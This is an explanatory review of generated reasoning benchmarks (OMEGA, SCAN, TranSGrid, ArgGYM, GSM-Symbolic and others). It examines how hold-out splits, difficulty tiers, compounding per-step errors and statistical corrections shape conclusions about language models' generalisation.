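| Exploratory | Find the rank of a matrix with three or four rows | Find the rank of a matrix with six rows |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
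| Transformative | Count paths through a 6 × 6 grid with nine scattered blocked cells | Count paths through a 10 × 10 grid in which nine blocked cells form a wall |

An exploratory test raises the complexity parameter past a cut-off and changes nothing else. Sun and colleagues set three requirements for compositional tests. Every skill in the test must appear separately in training, the training problems must be hard enough that the model learns each skill, and the test must require using the skills together, not just one after the other.

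This last requirement excludes many problems that other researchers call compositional. In the finite-field chains of *Select and Improve*, the model does apply its skills one after the other. A model could therefore succeed at composition in one paper and fail at it in another without contradiction.

The polynomial problem in the table shows how hard it is to meet the requirement. The two polynomials factor as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. A solver who finds only the real roots gets 1 for the first polynomial and ±2 for the second, and might conclude that they have no common factor. Root-finding alone therefore fails, as intended. But Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers, also works for polynomials. It divides one polynomial by the other, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and so on until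 the remainder is zero. This gives x² + 1 without finding roots or factoring, so the problem may test whether a model can extend one skill rather than combine two.

In another compositional setting, the model trains on circle geometry and on intersections of graphs. In the test problem, a circle of radius 4 moves so that its centre follows the points (t, t²), starting at t = 0, and the model must find when the circle is first tangent to the horizontal axis. This happens when the centre reaches a height of 4, so t² = 4 and t = 2. Sun and colleagues describe this as reducing to "pure 'equation solving'". The test problem is probably easier than either of the training problems.

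The compositional and transformative tests are also small, with 20 to 50 problems per setting, so each problem accounts for two to five percentage points of the score. The in-distribution and exploratory tests have 100.

### Can a problem require a new method?

Transformative problems are supposed to make the trained method fail, or at least take impractically long. In the wall problem, the blocked cells leave a single gap at the top. Every path must reach the top row before it gets to the wall, and the only choice is where to cross from the first column to the second, so there are ten paths. A solver who sees this can answer at once, but the insight isn't necessary, because the cell-by-cell method described earlier also gives ten after fewer than a hundred easy additions.

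The same is true of OMEGA's transformative problem about matrix rank. Its matrix has a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and a 0 everywhere else. Solvers are meant to see that the matrix can be written as the sum of two simple ones. But every row is a copy of the first or the second, so the trained method, which subtracts rows from one another, immediately turns all but two rows into zeros and gives the correct rank of 2.

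A third example makes a better case:

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

In training, the model learns to list the possible rational roots and test each one. Here that method fails because none of the candidates, ±1, ±2 and ±4, is a root. The intended solution substitutes x = t − 2/t, which turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. Solving this as a quadratic in t⁵ gives the exact root, the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, or about 0.196. A solver could also find 0.196 by repeatedly narrowing an interval, so the problem needs the substitution only if a decimal answer doesn't count.

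An experimenter can show that a particular method fails on a problem, as here, or that it takes too many steps. Showing that only the intended method works would require ruling out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of. Sun and colleagues ran into this difficulty when a trained model improved in one transformative setting. They read its solutions and found that it still used the familiar methods, which happened to work on some of the simpler problems.

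DELTA's transformative problems have a similar weakness. They use starting positions that make the object repeat its path forever, for example by bouncing straight up and down. Someone who notices the pattern can calculate the position directly, but a program that simulates every collision correctly should handle these cases too.

"Transformative" is therefore best read as "hard for the method practised in training". Experimenters could check even this more carefully by running that method as a program on every test problem and discarding those it solves with little computation. They would still have to read the model's successful solutions to see which method it used.

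### What does each kind of hold-out rule out?

Experimenters can hold out instances, templates, combinations of skills or whole families. Each is usually a stronger test than the one before, because it removes another way to succeed without the general skill.

Holding out instances rules out recall of particular answers, but not a shortcut that works for one template, such as always choosing the first option on the GRE's map questions. The parts of a new instance may also be very familiar. SCAN, an early test of composition from *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017), has 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which a neural network must translate into a series of actions. When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, their best network got 99.8% of them right. One held-out command was "jump opposite right after walk around right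 thrice", and the training set contained each of its two halves 83 times.

Holding out templates or seeds rules out methods that depend on one wording or one underlying problem. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues generate training problems from Ineq-Comp's 25 AM-GM seeds and keep the other 50 seeds out of training. A prover that has only learned to break down variants of the training seeds will do badly on variants of the held-out ones.

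If combinations of skills are held out of training, the model can't have learned the combined procedure as a single routine. The test works only if the model has mastered each skill, because otherwise it might fail for reasons unrelated to combining them. In SCAN's version, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself and on other verbs in every kind of command, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". In a separate test, Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the longer commands right.

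*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises the early SCAN results as almost perfect on the random split and very poor on the other two. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they came from recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and have since been replaced by other designs. The dispute about the splits is more useful. Nothing in the training commands shows that "jump" combines with other words in the way "walk" does, so a network has little basis for treating the two alike. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up from the same group, held out new arrangements of words that the networks had already seen in combination. The networks generalised more than before but still did not master the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went further and argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation at all.

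Holding out a whole family prevents a model from learning anything specific to that family in training, including its template, vocabulary and usual range of answers. This is normally the hardest test, but its difficulty depends on how the families are defined. OMEGA has separate families for the rank and the determinant of a matrix, but the same row operations solve both. A model trained on determinants could therefore pass a held-out test on rank with a method it already knew. Adding a second rotation to the bouncing-ball problem might well be a bigger step, even though it holds out only a combination rather than a whole family.

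### When the parts interfere with one another

Composition is also easier in SCAN because a solver can translate each part of a command separately and join the results. "Walk thrice", for example, means the same three steps whatever comes before it. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, built a task called TranSGrid in which translating the parts separately doesn't work.

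The solver receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. It can shift a row or column by one place, with the digit at the end wrapping around, swap a row or column with its neighbour, or rotate a 2 × 2 block. This gives 86 different moves. A program carries out the proposed moves and accepts any series that produces the target, even if it differs from the one that generated the problem.

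Some combinations of actions have a surprisingly small net effect. Suppose the solver shifts the first column up, the first row left, the column back down and the row back right. If the top-left corner of the board started as 1 2 above 5 6, it ends as 5 1 above 2 6, and the other cells are unchanged. These four actions move only three digits, while four random actions change about 19 cells on average, so it is hard to tell from the finished board which actions were used.

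Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on 30 million problems made from one to nine random actions. The networks had 0.96 million to 88 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Qi and colleagues then compared the networks' results on two sets of 4,800 new problems, with one to twelve actions per problem. The ordinary test set used random actions, as in training. Problems in the other set, which they also call TranSGrid, included up to three combinations like the one above, drawn from a list of twelve.

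All seven networks did worse on the second set. These are the results for the largest, first with a single answer and then with eight attempts, of which one had to be right:

| Problems | Single answer | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out problems | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, nine to twelve actions | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant with actions on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
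| Variant with all but the last action supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The gap also appears in problems with nine actions or fewer, so length alone doesn't explain it. Every network solved fewer than 40% of the problems with two of the special combinations, though only 10.8% of those problems are longer than any in training.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to two demands that earlier tests mostly leave out. The solver must discover rules about how actions interact, and it must work backwards from a result to the actions that caused it. They made two simplified variants, each removing one demand. In the first, the actions affect separate parts of the board wherever there are nine or fewer of them, and this closes the gap almost completely. In the second, the network receives every action but the last, much as a SCAN command spells out what to do. Qi and colleagues report that this variant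 also brings scores back to roughly the ordinary level, but it does so only with eight attempts. With a single answer, the largest network is still 14 points below that level. Eight attempts help more when there is only one action left to find, since even random guesses would include the right one about 9% of the time.

The variants don't isolate the two demands very well either. Actions on separate parts of the board don't interact, but they also leave visible traces, which makes working backwards easier.

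A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that training included too few examples of the special combinations. The training problems use random actions, which rarely produce them. The four-step trick described above would make up only about five of the 1.8 million training problems with four actions, and would appear somewhere in about 300 of the longer ones. One way to test whether the networks can learn such rules would be to include some of the twelve combinations in training much more often and test the networks on the others.

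TranSGrid still gives good reason not to read too much into a high score on SCAN. A network that passes SCAN can carry out a new combination when the command sets out the steps and the steps don't interfere, but it may not be able to find the steps itself or handle a step that undoes part of another. Low scores on SCAN remain informative, because those networks failed even under these easier conditions. The finite-field chains also give the model the order of the steps, whereas in Countdown the whole task is to find the right expression.

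## How are difficulty tiers set, and what do they measure?

To test whether a model can generalise from easy problems to harder ones, experimenters must decide which problems are harder. They can rank problems by a numerical parameter of the generator, by the work a conventional solver must do, by the scores of a few reference models, or by a statistical model that estimates problem difficulty and model ability together. These rankings often disagree. Even with a sensible ranking, accuracy can fall steeply from one tier to the next for reasons other than a missing skill.

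### Ranking by a generator parameter

OMEGA has a separate complexity parameter for each family. These are some of them:

| Family | Complexity parameter |
|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Logarithm of the answer |
| Mixed arithmetic | Number of operations |
| Matrix rank | Size of the matrix |
| Polynomial roots | Highest power |
| Intersections of graphs | Number of nested functions |
| Distributing letters among containers | Number of letters |
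| Circle geometry | Number of constructions |
| Paths through a grid | Size of the grid |

A program can compute these numbers before any model attempts the problem, but they don't always reflect the work involved. One of OMEGA's sample problems asks for the greatest common divisor of 3,450 and 24,380. Euclid's algorithm finds the answer, 230, in two divisions. For 6,765 and 10,946, it needs 19 divisions to find the answer, 1. Yet the first problem counts as more complex when complexity is measured by the logarithm of the answer. Larger matrices do take more work, but the work grows faster than the matrix size. Row elimination takes 14 multiplications for a 4 × 4 matrix and 140 for an 8 × 8 one.

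For their exploratory tests, Sun and colleagues set the training cut-off so that the base model (the model before their training) gets under 50% of the training problems right, which leaves it something to learn. If accuracy falls as complexity rises, every higher cut-off also meets this rule, so the rule sets only a minimum. A stronger base model would need a higher cut-off. In their main experiments on harder instances, training covers levels 1 and 2 in every area, although the base model starts at 30% accuracy on one kind of logic puzzle and below 15% in geometry. "Harder than the training problems" therefore refers to quite different levels of difficulty in the two areas.

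*SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of accuracy against difficulty and places a model's boundary where the curve first drops to 50%. Its benchmark, FRONTIER-4.5K, has 1,500 generated problems in each of three domains, which are manipulating symbols, chaining logical rules and answering questions about graphs. A formula turns the generator's settings into a difficulty score from 0 to 1. For the logic problems, it uses the length of the rule chain and the number of irrelevant facts. Since the formula normalises scores within each domain, a 0.5 in logic and a 0.5 in graphs need not be equally hard. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solves 88.8% of the symbol problems, 76.4% of the logic problems and 20.1% of the graph problems.

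Harder graph problems also have longer prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal state reacts to a small disturbance of the input. The reaction weakened as difficulty rose, largely because the prompts got longer, so they began comparing each problem with others of similar length. Accuracy curves need a similar check, because a model may have trouble with a long input even if the reasoning is simple.

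In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a problem's structure from those of its length. They used 2-SAT, a puzzle in which each clause has at most two options, such as "a is true or b is false". The solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause, or report that none exist. The researchers tested four models, varying one structural parameter at a time across seven values while keeping the number of clauses fixed.

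Some parameters strongly affected accuracy. In one family, a few variables are free and each of the others must equal a free variable or its opposite, and the ratio between these two groups had a large effect. Other parameters meant to control difficulty had no significant effect. For example, one family has a single clause that links its two halves, and placing this clause early or late in the list made no clear difference.

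The rules "if a then b", "if b then not a", "if not a then c" and "if c then a" are contradictory together, because they form a loop in which a leads to not a and not a leads back to a. At 75 clauses, such loops were harder when their two sides were equally long. This seems to be the reverse of what Es-sebbani and colleagues predicted. They expected loops with one much longer side to be hardest, since the solver would have to follow a long chain. Their explanation for the result is that the short side of an uneven loop is easier to track.

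Changes that left the logic intact also had large effects. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy in three families. When a language model retold the clauses as short stories, accuracy dropped by about 25 points. A 50-clause problem followed by a copy of itself with new names was about as hard as a problem with 100 different clauses, although someone who noticed the repetition would need to solve it only once.

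The height of a curve also depends on what the experimenter counts as success. In the family with free variables, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly answered that every 50-clause problem had a solution, but gave a valid solution only 8.3% of the time.

### Ranking by the work of a solver

A solver's running time seems a more principled measure because it reflects how much search a problem requires. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether running time predicts language models' accuracy on the general form of these puzzles, in which clauses can have more than two options.

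The main puzzles start from a network of points and lines. Each line is a variable set to 0 or 1, and each point has a rule fixing whether its lines must add up to an odd or an even total. Each line counts towards two points, so the totals across all points must add up to an even number. If an odd number of points need an odd total, no solution exists. Verma built unsolvable puzzles of this kind from ladder-shaped networks and from randomly connected ones, with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. At about 60 variables, Glucose, a standard solver, hit a median of 117 dead ends on the ladders and 5,550 on the random networks.

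The language models did not follow this ranking:

| Model | Ladders (easy for the solver) | Random networks (hard for the solver) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% | 30% |

Across all three models, the gap is 1.7 points, well within chance. However, the models received puzzles with only 12 to 30 variables, and the solver's work differs much less at those sizes. It differs by a factor of three to four at up to 24 variables and about ten at 36. The scores are also hard to interpret because none of these puzzles has a solution. A model that always answered "no solution" would have scored 100% on both kinds, so the differences may partly reflect when each model tends to give that answer.

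Surface features also seem to affect this tendency. On another impossible family, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 100% to about 7%, even though the logic was unchanged. Llama 4 got almost all of these problems wrong in either form.

A solver's work also depends on its method. Glucose builds a kind of proof that needs very many steps for the random networks. A person who recognised the network behind the clauses could refute either puzzle by counting the points that require an odd total, and in principle so could a language model. There was therefore no strong reason to expect the two rankings to match.

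### Ranking by the scores of reference models

Sun and colleagues set the difficulty tiers for DELTA's Manufactoria puzzles by testing four language models on problems from 14 families. They averaged the full-pass rates, the shares of programs that passed every test case, and used these averages to sort the families into Basic, Easy, Medium and Hard. GPT-5 was the only model with more than trivial success on the Medium families, and no model solved the Hard ones.

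This method needs no theory of what makes a puzzle hard, and it helps experimenters choose a tier for training a particular model. But the tiers reflect four models from 2025 as much as they reflect the puzzles. Very different results can also produce the same average. A family averages 25% if GPT-5 always solves it and the other three models never do, or if all four solve it a quarter of the time. Among families that every model fails, the method can't distinguish those slightly out of reach from those far beyond it.

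The tiers for DELTA's bouncing-ball problems are based on generator settings, such as the number of sides on the container and the speed of the ball. "Basic" means low settings here, although it means a high average score in another part of the benchmark. GPT-5 passes about 80% of the Basic problems with several balls but only about 30% of the Basic problems with several containers.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

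Item response theory, a standard tool of educational testing, puts problems and test-takers on one scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives a test-taker of ability θ the following chance of solving a problem of difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty, b. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Unlike a plain average, the estimate of b accounts for the ability of the models that attempted the problem, so adding a weak model to the test doesn't automatically make every problem look harder.

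The difficulty of each instance in a generated family is the family's average plus the instance's own deviation. If the deviations are small, the instances are interchangeable. For a model whose ability matches the family's average, deviations of around 0.2 keep the chance of success between about 45% and 55%. With deviations of around 2, it ranges from 12% to 88%, and putting all these instances in one tier would be misleading. One can also predict an instance's difficulty, b, from the generator's settings, for example as a weighted sum of the grid's size and the number of blocked cells. The fitted weights show which settings affect difficulty (radicals) and which don't (incidentals).

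The Rasch model assumes that problems have the same order of difficulty for everyone. In Verma's results, Llama 3.3 did better on the ladders and Llama 4 did better on the random networks, so no single pair of difficulties fits both models.

The assumption holds up better for the grammar problems in *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a set of rewriting rules and must decide whether they can produce a given string. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F, while C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72. These rules produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". Petty and colleagues tested eight models on 200 grammars with up to 500 rules of the kind that split one symbol into two. Grammars of similar size differed widely in difficulty, and most models agreed on which were hard. The main exceptions were two small versions of GPT-4.1,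 which accepted longer strings more often. A shared difficulty scale would therefore suit most of these models, and it would capture differences that grammar size does not.

Calibrating questions on language models is difficult in practice because a researcher may have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related, whereas schools can use thousands of pupils.

### How small errors become a collapse

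A model that knows a method perfectly can still fail a long problem, as with the five-step chains described earlier. If it makes independent mistakes in a fraction e of its steps and never corrects one, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1%, it completes 50 steps about 60% of the time and 200 steps about 13% of the time. The effect is more dramatic in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. An error rate of 0.1% per move gives these results:

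| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The method and the error rate are the same for any number of discs, but a graph of these results against the number of discs would make it look as if the model loses the skill at around ten. To solve ten discs 99% of the time, the model would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

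Real errors are rarely independent. A model that checks its work will do better than the formula predicts, and one that makes more mistakes as its text gets longer will do worse. Errors may also cluster in particular problems. For example, a model that gets 90% of all parts right on ten-part questions would answer 35% of the questions perfectly if its errors were independent. But it could also get 90% of the parts right by answering 80% of the questions perfectly and getting half the parts wrong in the rest.

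*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of clustering. Its generated problems concern conclusions that new information can overturn, such as concluding that a bird can fly before learning that it is a penguin. In 45 of 47 combinations of model settings and difficulty bands, perfect answers were more common than they would be if errors on single claims were independent. Errors on separate claims differ somewhat from errors in a chain of steps, but the calculation is the same.

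All-or-nothing marking can make a modest decline in performance look much steeper. In one of ArgGYM's tasks, the model must label each of several claims as accepted, rejected or undecided. Qwen3.5-27B's partial-credit score fell from 95.1 out of 100 on the first five levels to 84.5 on the last five, while its share of perfect answers fell from 72.5% to 10.0%.

The formula stops being useful when a model abandons the method. In the grammar problems, standard algorithms need work proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. Petty and colleagues found that the models' reasoning lengthened much more slowly than this, peaked at roughly a tenth of its permitted length while the strings were still short, and then shrank. Three of the models, all versions of GPT-4.1, showed their reasoning in full. According to GPT-5's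 classification of the responses, these models increasingly guessed from superficial features on longer strings instead of working through the rules. All the OpenAI models in this study date from spring 2025 or earlier.

### What did OMEGA's curves show in 2025?

Sun and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) on OMEGA, using 100 problems per complexity level. Accuracy was near 100% at the lowest levels and fell towards zero as complexity increased, although the solutions should have fitted within the models' output limits.

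In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses at the lowest difficulty level, its written reasoning shows that it reached the right answer and then changed it. Not knowing how to solve the problem can't explain these failures, at least not in any simple way.

Sun and colleagues also examined the model's wrong answers to the matrix rank problems. They used o4-mini to label each passage of the reasoning as computation, conjecture about the answer, or something else. The share of computation fell from about 65% at level 1 to below 40% at level 7, and the share of conjecture grew. The calculations that remained were more accurate at the higher levels. They conclude that the model failed partly because it tended to avoid long calculations, not only because it made arithmetic slips.

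This is plausible, but the comparison includes only wrong answers, which are a small and unusual group at level 1 and a much larger one at level 7. A fairer comparison would include the right answers at every level and also report the amount of computation, since a smaller share of a longer response can still be more computation.

OMEGA's letter-distribution problems give better evidence against slips as the only cause. At level 6, the models solved none of the problems, even with many attempts at each. Yet a program can solve the level-6 example that Sun and colleagues print by solving only 36 small subproblems and reusing the results. With an error rate of 1% per subproblem, a model using this method would solve the example about 70% of the time. Even with an error rate of 10%, it would have about an even chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. Either the models weren't using this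 method or they found each subproblem very difficult.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, started the best-known argument about such curves. It used four puzzles of variable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, two rows of n checkers swap places, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

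Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with versions that answer more directly. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) per response. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

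Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. One of its objections, that some of the River Crossing puzzles can't be solved, is correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, and with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six pairs or more, so zero scores on those puzzles don't measure the models' ability. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that a boat for k people can serve n pairs only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, which gives a limit of five pairs when k = 3.

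The objection about output limits is much weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a 13-disc solution takes about 82,000 and doesn't. An earlier draft of the comment put the limit at six or seven discs because it assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves at every step, an error Lawsen corrected after readers pointed it out. But most models failed before nine discs, where a solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models cut their answers short even when they had room to continue, citing an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

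A later rerun supports the correction. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit, which no response reached, and concluded that token limits were not the main factor. This doesn't rule out that models stop early even when they have tokens left.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, but there were too few trials for a firm result. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have memorised it. The test shows that these models could state the method, but not whether they could follow it for hundreds of moves.

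Slips at a rate of 1.8% per move would reduce success to about 57% at five discs, 32% at six, 10% at seven and 1% at eight. A curve that stays near 100% and then drops to zero within a disc or two would need another cause, such as a change of method or a decision to stop. With only 25 attempts per size, small differences from the predicted curve wouldn't mean much.

The most important objection to the difficulty tiers is that Shojaee and colleagues tie complexity to puzzle size and the number of moves required, which don't measure how hard each move is to find. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Blocks World has shorter solutions but many more choices at each step. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding its shortest solution, which the instructions asked for even though the checker accepted any valid one. A model could therefore make a hundred correct moves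 in the Tower of Hanoi and fail a much shorter Blocks World puzzle without any inconsistency in its abilities.

### Levels and scores in 2026

The models in that dispute are now well over a year old. ArgGYM provides scores for newer ones on a comparable generated benchmark, with 12 tasks at 15 levels. These are the shares of problems that some of the models solved completely, each at its best setting:

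| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 45.2% | 16.0% |

Every model still does worse at the higher levels, but the best one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, loses only about 12 points. It also does better with longer reasoning, solving 61.5% of the whole benchmark at its lowest reasoning setting and 82.4% at its highest. The tasks differ from OMEGA's and from the Apple puzzles, so the scores don't show how these models would do on either.

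Deveci and colleagues describe their levels as "structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty", because a higher level can bring longer derivations, more competing arguments and more distractions at once. When they controlled for such structural properties, the level itself had no detectable effect in 11 of the 12 tasks. In the task about the status of claims, errors were associated with longer derivations and undecided claims, but not with the number of claims in the question.

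A setting separate from the difficulty levels can affect scores more than the levels do. ArgGYM has two rules for comparing the strength of conflicting arguments: one compares their last uncertain steps, and the other compares their weakest parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems under the last-step rule and 71.8% under the weakest-part rule, a larger gap than the one between the lowest and highest levels. Part of this gap may come from differences in the problems, since the program generated a separate set for each rule. When Deveci and colleagues gave a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same 60 problems under both rules, it solved 26.7% under the last-step rule and 16.7% under the weakest-part rule. With another 60 problems, originally written for the last-step rule, the difference was only 3.3 points in the same direction, which could easily be chance.

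## Do models still solve a problem they know when it is rewritten?

Strong models usually still solve a problem when only the names or the wording change. Their accuracy falls more when the numbers or the setting change, but some of this drop occurs because the variants are harder than the originals, and some because models answer inconsistently even when the question stays the same. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much of the drop remains after accounting for both.

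### The drop in GSM-Symbolic

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 grade-school problems and on 50 new versions of each. They treated the 5,000 new versions as 50 separate tests of 100 questions. Scores varied noticeably from test to test, with more than 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst, and 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on most sets of new versions. These are some of the results, in per cent:

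| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names left scores close to those on the original questions, while changing the numbers lowered them further. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

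The two largest changes in their full results are probably copying errors. Gemma 7B appears to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama 3 8B appears to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. Each model's score on the new versions, and the spread of that score, are identical to those listed for its instruction-tuned version. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the test for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions.

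The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Some models did no better even when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the remark.

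It is less clear what these errors show about reasoning, because the numbers in school problems are normally meant to be used. Some of the added remarks are also ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39, a misreading that a pupil might well make too.

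### Why 5,000 variants count as about 200

A model tends to get most of the 50 versions of one problem right or most of them wrong. If it can't work out how to count the pans in the shrimp problem, for example, it will fail most versions, so the 50 results contain much less information than results on 50 unrelated problems.

Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result on one version says nothing about the others from its template, and 1 if all the versions always have the same result. For N questions in groups of m, the effective number of independent questions is

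N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 196. Ten versions of each problem would have given 182, and a million would give no more than 200. To learn much more, a researcher needs new templates. The value of 0.5 is realistic, since the differences between templates that Długosz and colleagues estimated for Gemma 7B imply roughly that value.

For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.1 points with 5,000 independent questions and 5.6 points with 196. Comparing the variants with their originals removes some of the noise, because a hard template lowers both scores. But each template has only one original, so generating more variants doesn't reduce the noise in those 100 original results. At 80% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the margin of error for the drop is also about 5.6 points, so many of the drops in GSM-Symbolic could be due to chance.

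Mirzadeh and colleagues originally tested whether the average of the 50 scores differed from the score on the original questions, which they treated as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that both scores are uncertain. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, and someone who doesn't should solve none. They show that Gemma2-9B fails some renamed versions of questions it answered correctly in their original form.

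This is a sensible standard for consistency, but failing it is not evidence of memorisation. A model that gets 5% of questions wrong at random, whatever names they use, will solve some originals and fail their renamed versions. It will do the reverse equally often, so its average will be the same on both. Contamination should lower the average on the renamed versions, so comparing averages still matters.

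### What the re-evaluation found

Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the 25 models again with a statistical model that allows for differences between templates. If p is the chance of a right answer, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + bv

Here a is the model's general level, u is the effect of the particular template, v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and b is the change due to rewriting. For each language model, they estimated b on 2,000 random selections of whole templates to see how much it depends on which templates are in the test.

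Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, all for the worse. But with 20 tests, about one should appear significant by chance even if rewriting has no effect. After a standard correction for this (the Holm–Bonferroni method), only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

A non-significant drop can still be real, and the results as a whole suggest that rewriting lowered scores. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Eight results were significant, when only one would be expected by chance. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so their results are not independent. If those questions were slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to score a little lower on the variants.

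There is some evidence that the variants were harder than the original questions. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers, and they measured each question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The load is 5.2 for Sophia's shrimps (6, 30, 10 and 90) and 5.9 for Sarah's clams (8, 40, 12 and 200). A higher load predicted more errors in four of the eight models with significant drops.

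When they controlled for the load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models, but larger numbers don't necessarily explain all four cases. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.33 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.59 times afterwards, a substantial change. For Gemma 2B, the figure only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, but that small change was enough to make the drop non-significant.

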